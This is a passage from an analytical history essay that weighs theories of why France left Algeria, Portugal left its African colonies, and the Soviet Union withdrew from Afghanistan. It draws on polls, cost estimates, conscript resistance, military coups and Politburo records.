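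By then France was in a political crisis. On February 8 French aircraft had bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef in pursuit of the FLN, killing about seventy people. Britain and the United States stepped in to mediate, and in April the National Assembly brought down the prime minister, Félix Gaillard, largely because deputies thought he was giving way to the Americans. His successor, Pierre Pflimlin, had mentioned the possibility of negotiating with the FLN. As the Musée de l'Armée recounts, settlers in Algiers responded on May 13 with a huge demonstration and set up committees of public safety with help from some officers. Paratroopers took Corsica eleven days later and planned to land in Paris. On June 1 the Assembly chose de Gaulle as prime minister, and in September voters approved a constitution with a much stronger president.

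The war had now brought down six prime ministers and the Fourth Republic. Mack's theory predicts that a long colonial war will divide the metropole, and this one did. But the people who made France ungovernable in 1958 were those who wanted to fight on. For several years, the Fourth Republic had been more or less too weak either to continue the war or to end it.

De Gaulle told the army to win, and between early 1959 and 1960 General Maurice Challe swept Algeria from west to east, using mobile reserves to break up the larger FLN units while other troops held the ground behind them. The FLN lost perhaps half its fighters inside the country. Its army in Tunisia and Morocco survived out of French reach, but the border fences kept it from entering Algeria.

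None of this made the population willing to be French. When de Gaulle visited Algeria in December 1960, Muslim crowds demonstrated with FLN flags in Algiers and other cities, although the army had broken the FLN's network in Algiers about three years earlier. Soldiers, police and settlers killed more than a hundred people. These demonstrations support the view that resistance made rule unworkable better than anything the guerrillas could still do in the mountains.

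### Whether de Gaulle led opinion or followed it

On September 16, 1959, de Gaulle announced that Algerians would choose their own future, with independence as one option. Durez (2021), in *De Gaulle et l'Algérie*, writes that de Gaulle's intentions when he returned to power the year before are still a mystery. Public opinion is easier to establish, provided we consider how each question was worded.

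| Date | Question, shortened | Independence or talks | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1956 | If things got much worse: negotiate independence, or use every military means? | 39% | 39% |
| July 1956 | The same | 45% | 23% |
| July 1957 | If forced to choose: total independence, or crush the rebellion? | 38% | 36% |
| January 1958 | Should the government seek cease-fire talks with the rebel leaders? | 56% | 25% |
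| August 1958 | Will Algeria have to get independence sooner or later? | 41% | 36% |
| February 1959 | The same | 51% | 29% |
| February 1959 | Do you favor negotiating with the FLN? | 52% | 27% |

The forced choices exaggerate support for independence. In July 1957 Ifop also offered three options, and only 18 percent picked complete independence, while 34 percent preferred home rule within the French Republic and 36 percent wanted Algeria to be ordinary French departments with equal rights for everyone. Support also varied widely by party. In September 1957, 89 percent of Communist sympathizers preferred independence to crushing the rebellion, compared with 31 percent of Socialists.

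Even so, support for talks rose as people became more optimistic about the war. In January 1958, 56 percent supported talks, up from 45 percent four months earlier. Only 11 percent thought the situation had worsened in the previous six months, while 29 percent thought it had improved, the most optimistic result since the war began. It is therefore hard to attribute the support for talks to a belief that France was losing. Perhaps people thought France could now bargain from strength.

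By February 1959, seven months before de Gaulle's announcement, majorities accepted both talks with the FLN and eventual independence, so he was behind the public on the main question. But an earlier majority for talks had not moved the governments of 1958, and de Gaulle himself moved slowly. Formal negotiations opened only in May 1961. Ifop's *Accords d'Evian* (2012) reports that when they succeeded, half of those polled thought France could have reached the same agreement sooner, and 22 percent disagreed.

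De Gaulle led the officers and politicians who had brought him to power, many of whom believed he would keep Algeria French. His prime minister, Michel Debré, had been one of the fiercest defenders of French Algeria. The Fourth Republic's leaders had depended on coalitions that a few dozen deputies could bring down, but de Gaulle could appeal directly to voters. Polls tracked by the Revue Politique et Parlementaire show that he remained very popular throughout the war. On January 8, 1961, 75 percent of those voting in a referendum approved his policy of self-determination. The policy was already sixteen months old, but the vote made it clear to the army that disobeying him meant defying the country.

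The settlers had few defenders left in mainland France. In May 1959, 38 percent of respondents felt solidarity with them and the same share did not. In August 1961, 69 percent were unwilling to help pay them compensation if Algeria drove them out. On April 8, 1962, 90.7 percent of voters approved the peace terms in a referendum that excluded Algeria. The voters therefore included parents whose sons would return from the war, but not the million settlers who stood to lose their homes.

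The terms left France with some of what it had wanted, including nuclear test sites in the Sahara for five years, a naval base for fifteen and protected rights for its oil companies. Debré's government had tried to keep the whole Sahara, where French companies had found oil in 1956, but de Gaulle gave up that claim in September 1961 to get the talks moving. The concessions France won look more like an attempt to limit its losses than its reason for leaving.

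### The conscripts and the generals' revolt

On the night of April 21, 1961, Challe and three other retired generals seized Algiers with a Foreign Legion parachute regiment and a few allied units. They hoped the rest of the army would join them and force de Gaulle to drop negotiations. Two days later he appeared on television in uniform and ordered soldiers to use every means to block the rebels. Conscripts all over Algeria heard the speech on transistor radios.

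Many then refused to obey officers who sided with the revolt. They held meetings in barracks, cut communications, hid vehicle keys and in some places locked up their commanders. Challe had not planned to fight his own soldiers. He surrendered on April 26, and the revolt ended.

The conscripts' resistance made it very hard for the generals to use most of the army, which was about three-quarters conscript. But most senior officers had not joined the revolt in the first place. The navy stayed loyal, air force pilots flew transport planes to France, and many commanders waited to see who would win. The revolt might have failed without the conscripts' resistance, though probably not in four days. De Gaulle and the conscripts both had reason to credit that resistance with the revolt's defeat. The French public remained nervous about the officers. In August, only 31 percent thought the officers could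 be trusted if there were another attempt against the government, and 32 percent thought they could not.

Conscription therefore mattered in a way that neither Mack nor Merom emphasizes. It had given France enough soldiers to suppress the FLN, and it now gave the president an army that would not fight to stop him from leaving Algeria. Professional soldiers had felt abandoned in Indochina and were determined not to lose again, but most conscripts wanted to go home.

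### The argument that Algeria cost too much

Raymond Cartier, a journalist at *Paris Match*, toured French Africa in 1956 and asked his readers what they were getting for their money. He pointed out that the Netherlands had prospered since losing Indonesia, and suggested that France might do better to build its roads, schools and hospitals at home. The argument appealed to conservatives who had no sympathy for anticolonial movements.

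The philosopher Raymond Aron made a more careful case in *La Tragédie algérienne* (1957). The Muslim population was growing fast and was far poorer than the French. If France made Algerians full citizens, it would owe them French wages, schools and family benefits, which it couldn't afford. If it refused, it would have to rule them by force indefinitely. Aron thought resettling the Europeans in France might be cheaper than continuing the war. At a press conference on April 11, 1961, shortly before the generals' revolt, de Gaulle made the argument official, saying that Algeria cost France more than it brought in and that decolonization was therefore in the national interest.

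For a long time, the standard support for this view was a 1984 book by the historian Jacques Marseille. Most French colonies imported more than they exported, year after year. Marseille inferred that French taxpayers and investors covered the gap with large transfers, and that this money would have been more useful at home. In 2014, the economist Elise Huillery tested this for French West Africa using the colonial budgets and found that France had spent very little there.

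Huillery then joined Denis Cogneau and two other economists to do the same for most of the empire in *Colonialism on the Cheap*. They counted military spending, civil subsidies, cheap loans and unpaid debts from 1833 to 1962. The total averaged 1.3 percent of French GDP a year, and 82 percent of it was military. Before 1940 the average never exceeded about 0.6 percent in any period. From 1946 to 1962 it was 3.2 percent, and at the height of the two wars the empire accounted for up to 16 percent of central government spending.

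Their work also explains Marseille's trade gap. French soldiers in Algeria spent their pay in local shops, and the army bought local supplies. Algerians and settlers could use those francs to buy French imports, so a colony could run a trade deficit without receiving development aid. DIAL's *Un empire à bas coût ?* (2026), a summary from the research unit to which several of the economists belong, puts this local military spending at 6.7 percent of colonial GDP on average, more than the average trade deficit of 5.1 percent. Meanwhile, private money worth about 4.5 percent of colonial GDP flowed to France each year. That last figure is less certain because the economists calculated it as the remainder after the items they could measure.

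*L'empire bon marché, une excellente affaire*, a review in the journal *Annales*, treats the findings as a challenge to both Cartier and Marseille, and concludes that the empire may not have been a good deal but was at least cheap. This seems right for the territories Cartier visited. Over the whole period, West Africa cost France 0.09 percent of GDP a year and Equatorial Africa 0.04 percent, although spending there rose after 1946.

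De Gaulle's complaint about the cost was truer, but mainly because of the war. Algeria cost France a great deal in 1961, and most of the money went on soldiers fighting people who wanted France to leave. French taxpayers had easily afforded the colony before the rebellion. The cost was therefore partly a result of resistance, as it was for Britain in Palestine, and can't be treated as a cause separate from the FLN's efforts.

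Aron's argument holds up better than the others because it concerned what an acceptable French Algeria would have cost. The empire had been cheap because France spent so little on the people it ruled. DIAL estimates that equal public spending per person in France and the colonies would have required transfers between 17 and 200 times larger than the actual ones. Actual aid averaged 0.21 percent of French GDP, so even the lowest multiple comes to about 3.6 percent a year, more than the empire cost during the wars, with no end date. France took a first step toward equal spending in 1958 with the Constantine Plan, a program of housing, factories and schools for Algeria. At its start, French civil subsidies came to as much as 16 percent of Algeria's GDP, and the FLN still insisted on independence.

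## Whether a government free of elections could hold on: Portugal, 1961–1974

Portugal's rulers could ignore most of the pressures that brought down the French Fourth Republic. António de Oliveira Salazar, who dominated the government from about 1930, censored the press, jailed opponents and held elections that the opposition had no chance of winning. His government fought colonial wars in Angola from 1961, in Guinea-Bissau (then Portuguese Guinea) from 1963 and in Mozambique from 1964. Marcelo Caetano, who replaced him in 1968, relaxed the system a little but continued all three wars.

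If democracies lose small wars because their citizens can object, as Merom argues, Portugal's dictatorship should have had a big advantage. Portugal did hold out for thirteen years, nearly twice as long as France fought in Algeria, though it was one of the poorest countries in Western Europe. Then its own officers overthrew the government, and within nineteen months Portugal had left Africa.

### What thirteen years cost

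About 800,000 young men from European Portugal, which had some nine million people, served in Africa. The army also took in more than 500,000 Africans, who by the 1970s made up over 40 percent of the regular troops. In 1973 roughly 1 percent of European Portugal's people were serving in Africa, nearly four times the peak share of Americans serving in Vietnam.

The official count for the Portuguese side is a little over 8,000 soldiers dead and more than 30,000 wounded. Some later totals include more of the African auxiliaries and come closer to 10,000 dead. The official figure means about one death for every 160 men who served, half the French rate in Algeria. Nobody kept a proper count of civilian deaths, nearly all of them African, but estimates reach about 110,000.

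Some historians report that the war took a fifth of the state budget, and others two-fifths. The lower figure covers only the extraordinary spending most directly related to the war. *The Financial Costs of the Portuguese Colonial War, 1961-1974* (Ferraz, 2021) found that this spending averaged 22 percent of state expenditure and 3.1 percent of GDP. The higher figure covers all military spending, including forces that Portugal would have kept in peacetime. *Grande Guerra e Guerra Colonial* (Ferraz, 2019) found that this total rose from 3 percent of GDP in 1960 to 5 percent in 1961 and 6 percent in 1966–71.

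The two figures are consistent. If 3.1 percent of GDP was 22 percent of the budget, the whole budget was only about 14 percent of GDP, so military spending of 5 or 6 percent of GDP would take between 35 and 43 percent of the budget. Relative to the economy, the war cost Portugal about as much as the empire had cost France between 1946 and 1962, and it took so much of the budget because the Portuguese state spent little on anything else.

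Portugal was not running out of money either. The economy grew fast in the 1960s, and from 1972 military spending fell back to 5 percent of GDP because GDP was growing faster than the spending. If the expense had been weakening the government, it should have been in more trouble in 1968 than in 1974.

### Young men who left

The regime had more difficulty finding soldiers. Cardina and Martins, in *Evading the War*, count 8,639 desertions in the army's records between 1961 and 1973. The annual number rose from fewer than 100 at first to 949 in 1969 and 1,405 in 1973. The total is incomplete for the navy and air force, and it omits most men who were caught or gave themselves up. More than half of the deserters left from Portugal itself or its Atlantic islands. Most of those who deserted in Africa were local recruits.

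Four generals gave a far lower figure in a 1977 book, putting desertions in the colonies at 181 up to 1973. They wanted to show that the country had supported the war, which they called a betrayed victory in the book's title. Leaving out African recruits would not explain the gap, because the records that Cardina and Martins cite show about 230 desertions by soldiers from Portugal in Angola and Mozambique in 1971 and 1972 alone.

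Far more men never turned up. About 200,000 of the million registered for service missed their medical inspection, and the share rose from 11.6 percent in 1961 to over 20 percent by 1970. Cardina estimates that another 10,000 to 20,000 passed the inspection but failed to report for duty. Not all of these men were objecting to the war. In 1933, in peacetime, 16.6 percent had missed inspection, and during the colonial wars the rate was highest in the northeast and the islands, where emigration was heaviest. Well over a million people left Portugal between 1960 and 1974, many of them illegally to France, where wages were several times higher. A young man from a poor village might leave for the wages and also be glad to avoid four years of military service.

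Emigration probably helped the regime in the short run. Emigrants living near Paris couldn't demonstrate in Lisbon, and the money they sent home paid for imports. The Communist Party, the best-organized opposition group, also worried about losing members, and in 1967 it told them not to desert individually. But the army noticed the missing men, and the government offered amnesties in 1968 and 1969. Two years later, officials were still worried about how many men had missed inspection.

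By then, news of the war was also getting past the censors. Small Catholic groups circulated it, students took up the issue after 1969, and the army complained in an internal document that the mood at home was deteriorating. None of this approached the scale of the French demonstrations of 1960–62, and it didn't make Caetano change course.

### Why Lisbon held on

In 1963 President Kennedy sent the diplomat George Ball to persuade Salazar to accept gradual decolonization. Ball reported that Portugal was ruled by Salazar and two long-dead explorers, Vasco da Gama and Prince Henry the Navigator. He was partly right that Salazar was living in the past, but Salazar also knew that anticolonialism was spreading. In 1957 he had publicly described it as one of the winds dominating the world. He thought Portugal would be insignificant without its overseas territories, and that a firm government could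 outlast foreign pressure.

Bruno Cardoso Reis, in his chapter of Jerónimo and Pinto's book, shows that many of Salazar's opponents agreed with him about the empire. General Norton de Matos, the candidate of the united opposition in 1949, insisted that Portugal and its colonies were one nation. António de Almeida Santos, a later opponent who helped manage the final handover, believed that most of the country had backed Salazar when he sent troops to Angola in 1961. Fraga, in *A Guerra Colonial*, attributes much of the support for the empire to schooling and propaganda, and traces the fear of losing Africa to the nineteenth century. After Brazil became independent, many Portuguese thought their country could not survive without African territories.

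So free elections might not have ended the war sooner. Reis points to France, a democracy with similar beliefs about its empire, which took until 1962 to leave Algeria. The best chance of an early change in Portugal came in April 1961, when senior commanders tried to remove Salazar. They had talked to the American embassy about a long transition to self-determination, which need not have meant independence. Salazar dismissed them. Still, a freely elected government would probably have been more open to pressure from its allies, and it's hard to believe voters would have put up with thirteen years of conscription for the wars in Africa.

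The settlers were another reason for staying. Their number grew during the wars, to more than 300,000 in Angola. The Polynational War Memorial's *Mozambique War of Independence* gives about 250,000 for Mozambique in 1975, and other estimates are nearer 200,000. Mack expected them to obstruct any withdrawal, as settlers had in Algeria. But they had much less influence in Lisbon than Algeria's settlers had in Paris, because Portugal had no free parliament where they could help form or bring down governments.

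Mack thought economics was perhaps as powerful a reason for Portugal to stay as the settlers were. Angola had coffee, diamonds and iron, and an American company began pumping oil there in 1968. Britain and France could give up the expense of governing and keep their investments and trade. Portugal could not, he argued, because foreign companies increasingly controlled the main businesses in its colonies, and Portugal's share of the profits depended on its power to make the rules. Without that power, British, American or South African firms would take the business.

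In the earlier example of informal control, friendly successors would preserve 7 of a colony's 10 units of value, so fighting made sense only if the chance of success was above 67 percent. If leaving would preserve just 1 unit, fighting makes sense above 22 percent. A weak economy can therefore make a ruler more willing to fight, because the ruler would keep less after leaving. Portugal also had few friendly successors. Jerónimo and Pinto describe a late colonial government that modernized the economy and the administration but resisted giving Africans political and civic rights. Portugal therefore had no equivalent of the African politicians who had sat in the French parliament.

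The economic case for keeping the colonies was weakening by the 1970s. The colonies took about a quarter of Portugal's exports in 1960 and about 15 percent in 1973, while trade with Western Europe grew. Younger officials and businessmen wanted closer ties with the European Community, and Mack reports that they thought this would require ending the wars. But the jump in oil prices at the end of 1973 made Angola worth more than ever, months before the regime fell. Neither oil nor settlers can explain why Portugal fought so hard for Guinea-Bissau, which had almost none of either.

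### Three wars at different stages

| | Angola | Mozambique | Guinea-Bissau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting began | 1961 | 1964 | 1963 |
| Troops on the Portuguese side, 1973 | About 65,000 | About 51,000 | About 32,000 |
| Share of Portuguese military deaths | About two-fifths | About a third | About a quarter |
| Opponents | Three rival movements | Mainly Frelimo | PAIGC |
| Position in early 1974 | Portugal had the upper hand | Frelimo was advancing into the center | Portugal was losing control of the borders |

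Of Portugal's three African wars, the one in Angola began with the most violence. In March 1961 rebels in the north killed several hundred settlers and many more African plantation workers, and the army and armed settlers killed thousands of people in reprisal. By the early 1970s, though, the three independence movements were fighting one another as well as the Portuguese, the main towns were safe, and the economy was booming. An officer who had served only in Angola could reasonably believe that Portugal was winning.

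The war in Mozambique was going less well. In 1970 General Kaúlza de Arriaga launched a huge offensive against Frelimo in the far north and captured many of its bases. Frelimo shifted its effort west to Tete province, where Portugal was building the Cahora Bassa dam, and by 1973 it was attacking in the center of the country. That July *The Times* of London reported that Portuguese troops had massacred villagers at Wiriyamu, and Portuguese censors couldn't stop the story abroad. In January 1974, after guerrillas killed a settler's wife, crowds of whites in the port of Beira jeered at army officers for failing to protect them.

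Guinea-Bissau was the smallest of the three colonies, with about half a million people, less than a twentieth of their total population. The PAIGC, led by the agronomist Amílcar Cabral, had bases in neighboring Guinea and Senegal and controlled much of the countryside. General António de Spínola, who became governor in 1968, built schools and clinics, recruited African units and tried to negotiate. In 1972 he met Senegal's president, Léopold Senghor, who offered to mediate. Caetano refused to let the talks continue, and Spínola later quoted him as saying he would rather leave Guinea through an honorable military defeat than through an agreement with terrorists. Caetano feared that any bargain there would set a precedent for Angola and Mozambique. In the earlier inequality, V was close to zero for Guinea-Bissau, but B, what the government stood to lose by backing down, was enormous.

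Cabral's assassination in January 1973 didn't stop the PAIGC. In March its fighters began shooting down Portuguese aircraft with Soviet shoulder-fired missiles. The pilots flew less often and more cautiously, so isolated garrisons lost much of their air support and wounded men had to wait longer for evacuation. In May the army abandoned its post at Guileje, near the southern border, and barely held two others. Reis writes that several outposts were close to becoming a Portuguese Dien Bien Phu. The PAIGC declared independence in September, and dozens of countries recognized it within weeks.

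At the time of the coup, Portugal still held the capital and the other towns in Guinea-Bissau, so it hadn't been beaten there. But it had no obvious way to win, and its position was getting worse. Of the three wars, this one best fits the view that resistance made rule unworkable.

### From a promotion decree to a coup

Censorship hid much of this from people in Lisbon, but not from the officers doing the fighting. Many career captains served three two-year tours in about ten years. Few young men wanted to take their place, and the Military Academy could not fill its classes. The army increasingly relied on conscripts with some university education to lead its companies.

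In July 1973 the government tried to keep some of these men. A decree allowed conscript officers to join the permanent officer corps after two semesters at the academy instead of the usual four years, and counted their earlier service toward seniority. Some would therefore have outranked captains who had been career soldiers for much longer. Officers in Guinea-Bissau protested in August, and in September more than a hundred met secretly at a farm near Évora, in southern Portugal.

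By the end of the year the government had backed down over promotions. The officers kept meeting and soon began to complain about the war itself and the regime that wouldn't end it. Their group became known as the Armed Forces Movement. That they continued after winning suggests pay and rank were not their main concern, though the dispute had brought them together and skeptics see it behind their later talk of liberation. The officers also remembered Goa, Portugal's colony in India. When an overwhelming Indian force invaded in December 1961, Salazar ordered the small garrison to fight to the death, then punished officers who had surrendered. Officers serving in Guinea-Bissau could expect similar treatment if that colony fell.

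On February 22, 1974, Spínola, by then deputy chief of the armed forces, published *Portugal e o Futuro* (*Portugal and the Future*). He argued that the wars had no military solution and proposed a federation in which the African territories would gradually govern themselves. The Portuguese had heard this argument from exiles and illegal newspapers, but never from the country's most famous general. Caetano later wrote that when he finished the book he knew a coup was inevitable. In March he summoned the senior generals to swear loyalty. Spínola and his superior, Francisco da Costa Gomes, stayed away, and Caetano dismissed both.

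The movement's first attempt, on March 16, failed when only one regiment marched. The second, on April 25, succeeded in less than a day. Early that morning troops occupied the radio stations, the airport and the ministries in Lisbon, and hardly any unit would fight for the government. Crowds filled the streets and put carnations in the soldiers' rifles. Caetano, surrounded in a police barracks, insisted on surrendering to Spínola so that power wouldn't pass to the crowds. The secret police shot four people dead, and soldiers killed a secret police employee.

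Cardina, in *The Portuguese Colonial War and the African Liberation Struggles*, describes the plotters as middle-ranking officers who refused to continue a war that was already lost politically. Their role fits part of Merom's theory, since the state depended heavily on them and they had come to reject its demands. They had no legal way to change its policy, so they removed the government by force. The absence of free elections gave Salazar and Caetano several more years at most, and it left the army as the only body that could end the war.

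### The rush to leave

The officers hadn't agreed on what would happen in Africa. Ernesto Melo Antunes, who wrote most of their program, left out independence and self-determination because the subject was still too delicate. Spínola became president and tried to set up his federation, with referendums after a long transition.

He no longer had an army that would do it. Soldiers who had heard that the war was a mistake saw no reason to die in it. In Guinea-Bissau, officers removed the governor on April 26 and were soon talking to the PAIGC. In Mozambique, some units arranged their own truces with Frelimo. In Lisbon, left-wing groups campaigned against sending more troops. The independence movements could see all this, so they refused a cease-fire without a promise of independence.

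On July 27 a new law recognized the colonies' right to independence. Reis notes that Spínola tried to save face by claiming it matched what he had always wanted. On September 7 Portugal agreed to hand Mozambique over to Frelimo the following June. Settlers in Mozambique's capital seized the radio station in protest but gave up within days. Portugal recognized Guinea-Bissau on September 10, and Spínola resigned at the end of the month.

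Angola, where Portugal had been winning the war, had the worst ending. In January 1975 the three movements agreed to share power, but by the summer they were fighting a civil war. The last Portuguese high commissioner left in November after granting independence to the Angolan people as a whole, because there was no government to hand power to. At least half a million settlers and others fled Africa for Portugal, mostly from Angola. Portugal kept very little of its economic position, much as Mack had expected, while the American oil company kept pumping oil.

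### What Mack had foreseen

Mack finished the main text of his article before the coup and added a conclusion and some notes afterward. In the main text he grouped Portugal with the Soviet Union, as closed regimes that had either crushed their opponents or not yet been beaten. He identified three camps in Portugal's ruling elite: those committed to Africa, those who looked to Brazil and those who looked to Europe. He also noted that Portugal depended on its NATO allies for weapons and that thousands of Portuguese were showing their discontent by leaving the country.

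That was a good account of the pressures, but it left out the people who acted on them. His pages on Portugal never mention discontented officers, even though he writes elsewhere in the article that some senior American officers wanted to leave Vietnam before the army's morale collapsed completely.

In his conclusion he treated the coup as support for his argument. He said that Spínola, by admitting that the wars were unwinnable, had "in fact admitted defeat", and that neither the settlers nor the independence movements would accept a federation. He was right, and before the article went to press he added a note saying that Lisbon had dropped the idea. In the same note he corrected his expectation that the settlers might well declare independence on their own, as Rhodesia's had. The threat in Mozambique had faded as whites left for Portugal and South Africa, though he called Angola unclear.

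Mack's claim that the coup supports his argument is fair about the division of the elite but weaker about its cause. He says military losses matter strategically only when they cause political trouble in the metropole, but the Portuguese officers' movement took shape partly in Bissau, among men who could see firsthand that garrisons were in danger. The camp that favored closer ties with Europe eventually won, and Portugal applied to join the European Community in 1977.

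## Whether rulers changed their minds: the Soviet Union, 1979–1991

Portugal's wars ended when officers removed the rulers who wanted to go on fighting, but the Soviet leaders whose troops left Afghanistan in February 1989 stayed in office. They had faced no competitive elections during the war and no protests as large as France's, and their army was the largest in Europe. Mack wrote that when leaders give in during such wars, the reason isn't "a sudden change of heart". Mikhail Gorbachev, who became general secretary of the Communist Party in March 1985, is the most likely exception.

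By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had given up its occupation of Afghanistan, its control of allied states in Eastern Europe and finally its own republics. The three withdrawals had different causes.

### Afghanistan: decided in 1985, finished in 1989

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 to rescue a communist government that was losing a civil war. In *A Long Goodbye*, Kalinovsky (2009) finds that Soviet leaders began looking for a way out soon afterward. According to minutes in the Bukovsky Archive's *Withdrawal from Afghanistan* (2016), the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, was already discussing a possible withdrawal while Yuri Andropov was leader. But Andropov told colleagues in March 1983 that their real opponent was American imperialism, so they could not back off.

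Gorbachev told the Afghan leader, Babrak Karmal, in their first conversation that Soviet troops could not stay forever. On October 17, 1985, the Politburo decided in principle to withdraw them, according to *Afghanistan and the Soviet Withdrawal 1989* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2009). More than 3,000 Soviet soldiers died between that decision and the departure of the last troops on February 15, 1989.

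The Politburo discussed the war on November 13, 1986. Gorbachev said that without a new approach they would be fighting for another twenty or thirty years, and he wanted the troops out within two. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, said that Soviet soldiers had at some point occupied every piece of land in Afghanistan, yet the rebels held most of it. Fifty thousand men could not close the border. In the official record, the Wilson Center's *CPSU CC Politburo Meeting Minutes (excerpt)* (1986), he adds, "We have lost the battle for the Afghan people." *Politburo on Afghanistan* (Chernyaev, 1986), a Gorbachev aide's notes, has only "We have lost this battle", which sounds more like a military defeat. But in the official record Akhromeyev also says that the army could hold its position indefinitely. It could not produce a government that Afghans would obey. Another official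 reported that Kabul controlled 5 million of the country's 18 million people.

This is good evidence, from the general responsible for the war, that resistance had made rule unworkable. But the Soviet Union had never made an effort close to France's in Algeria. It kept about 120,000 men in Afghanistan, less than a third of the French force, although Afghanistan had more people than Algeria. American analysts thought it clearly could send many more. The Wilson Center's *Notes from Politburo Meeting, 26 February 1987 (Excerpt)* (1987) record that Gorbachev raised the possibility of another 200,000 troops and dismissed it because it would mean "the collapse of our whole cause". By then his cause was reform at home and better relations with the West, and a bigger war would have ruined both.

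### What the war cost

In January 1988 the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, sent Gorbachev the state planning agency's figures on Soviet spending in Afghanistan, now available from the National Security Archive as *Справка о расходах СССР в Афганистане* (1988). The table lists them beside the yearly death counts that *Pravda*, the party newspaper, published in August 1989.

| | Military spending, million rubles | Economic aid, million rubles | Soviet deaths |
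|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1,579 | Not listed | 2,343 |
| 1985 | 2,624 | Not listed | 1,868 |
| 1986 | 3,197 | 453 | 1,333 |
| 1987 | 4,116 | 1,258 | 1,215 |

Spending rose while deaths fell, and this was deliberate. "It's better to pay with money and kerosene, not with men," Ryzhkov said at a Politburo meeting in January 1987.

Leaders did not have reliable cost figures when they decided to leave. At that same meeting, more than a year after the decision in principle, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, put the cost at a billion rubles a year and said that Ryzhkov didn't yet have detailed figures (Wilson Center, *Notes from Politburo Meeting, 21-22 January 1987 (Excerpt)*, 1987). The true cost for 1986 was more than three times Shevardnadze's estimate.

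Even the true cost was affordable. The 1987 total of 5.4 billion rubles was well under 1 percent of Soviet national income. The CIA's *The Costs of Soviet Involvement in Afghanistan* (1987) estimated that the war took 2 to 2.5 percent of defense spending and was not a substantial drain on the economy. Its analysts wrongly inferred that Moscow would pay whatever was necessary, when the Politburo had already decided to withdraw. Gorbachev later listed Afghanistan among the causes of the budget deficit, along with falling oil prices and the Chernobyl nuclear accident. But in the same remarks, from a news report reprinted by Sikh Heritage Education (1989), he said that his anti-alcohol campaign had lost the state 40 billion rubles in revenue. That was three times what the state spent on the war from 1984 to 1987.

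The deaths mattered more to the Politburo, though they were few for a country of about 285 million. The party leadership's May 1988 letter to members, published by the National Security Archive as *CC CPSU Letter on Afghanistan* (1988), gives 13,310 dead, 35,478 wounded and 301 missing. Gregory's *Lenin's Brain* puts deaths for the whole war at almost 15,000, out of 620,000 who served. A Soviet soldier in Afghanistan was about twice as likely to die as a French soldier in Algeria, but the Soviet Union lost only about a tenth as many soldiers relative to its population as France had.

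### Families and the press

For most of the war, censors kept the fighting out of the newspapers. The army sent the dead home in sealed zinc coffins, and officials often discouraged families from mentioning Afghanistan on the gravestone. Relatives wrote to the authorities, and the New Statesman (2009) recounts that Gorbachev and other leaders received many letters asking why "our boys" were dying in a faraway country. In April 1985 Chernyaev noted a "torrent" of such letters to *Pravda* and the party's Central Committee, and Gorbachev quoted from some at the October meeting where the leaders made the decision.

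So there is evidence of discontent from before the decision to withdraw, which any explanation based on failing resolve needs. Ro'i also finds in *The Bleeding Wound* that public opinion had begun to turn by the mid-1980s. But the letter writers could not vote Gorbachev out, and he had told Karmal that the troops would leave a full seven months before he quoted the letters to the Politburo. He probably chose letters that supported a policy he already wanted, though they may have made it embarrassing for his colleagues to defend the war.

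Press coverage came too late to cause the decision to withdraw. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets open up on Afghanistan* reports that an official gave the first Soviet estimate of the dead in May 1988, the month the troops began to leave. Colonel Kim Tsagolov criticized the war in a letter to the defense minister in August 1987 and later in the magazine *Ogonyok*. The army expelled him in 1988, so open criticism was still dangerous even after the government had announced that it was leaving.

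### Why leaving took more than three years

Kalinovsky argues that Soviet leaders feared for their reputation as defenders of Third World countries. This expected loss from backing down is B in the earlier inequality, and the Politburo was open about it. Yegor Ligachev, the second most powerful man in the party, admitted in January 1987 that the attempt to bring Afghans freedom by military means had failed, but he refused to leave the way the Americans had left Vietnam. Gorbachev warned against pulling out Soviet advisers too fast, since everyone would see that "we're running away."

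If Gorbachev ended the war, he would also have to tell the families of the dead what it had been for. Past casualties are no reason to keep fighting, but having to explain them made it harder for him to leave without something that looked like success. History News Network quotes him as saying that a million soldiers had passed through Afghanistan, apparently in vain, and asking, "So why did those people die?" His figure of a million was too high.

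Gorbachev needed a government in Kabul that could survive a Soviet withdrawal. In 1986 Moscow replaced Karmal with Mohammad Najibullah, who offered to share power with some of his opponents. Soviet agencies got in his way by backing rival factions in the Afghan party. The United States kept arming the rebels, even after the Geneva agreement of April 1988. As the deadline for withdrawal approached, Najibullah pleaded for help, and Shevardnadze, the civilian foreign minister, suggested leaving some troops behind. The Soviet military leadership insisted on a complete withdrawal, unlike the French generals who had risen against de Gaulle to stay in Algeria.

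The Soviet Union kept paying to support Najibullah's government after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. In March 1990 the Soviet government was considering military supplies worth 1.8 billion rubles for that year, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *Military assistance* (2017). Najibullah stayed in power until April 1992 and fell soon after Russia cut off supplies. This looks like informal control, and for three years it worked better than most people had expected. But it was expensive, and by 1986 the Soviet aim had already shrunk to a neutral neighbor without American bases.

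### When Moscow did use force in Eastern Europe

The Soviet Union had dominated Eastern Europe since its army drove the Germans out in 1944–45. In October 1956 Hungarians rose against their communist government. On October 30 the leaders in Moscow agreed to negotiate a withdrawal of Soviet troops, but the next day they reversed the decision. Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, argued that the Western powers would take a withdrawal as weakness. Britain and France had just attacked Egypt, and he did not want to lose Hungary as well as Egypt. The Soviet army invaded in force on November 4. About 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers died in the revolt.

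In Czechoslovakia in 1968, the ruling communists themselves abolished censorship and promised a more democratic socialism. After months of hesitation, Moscow and its allies sent in about 250,000 troops on the night of August 20. The Czechoslovak army stayed in its barracks, and more than a hundred civilians died. Soviet leaders had little reason to hold back, as Mack pointed out, because the stakes were high and intervening did them little harm.

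By 1980 Soviet leaders were less willing to send troops abroad. In Poland the independent trade union Solidarity had recruited about ten million members within months. Andropov, then head of the secret police, had been ambassador in Budapest during the 1956 invasion of Hungary. Kalinovsky quotes him conceding that "the quota of interventions abroad has been exhausted." In December 1981 he told the Politburo that it could not risk sending troops even if Solidarity took power, partly because of the sanctions that would follow. Nobody found out whether he meant it, because Poland's leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, imposed martial law three days later. But the change had begun among the older leaders, more than three years before Gorbachev took power.

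### Whether the bloc had become a burden

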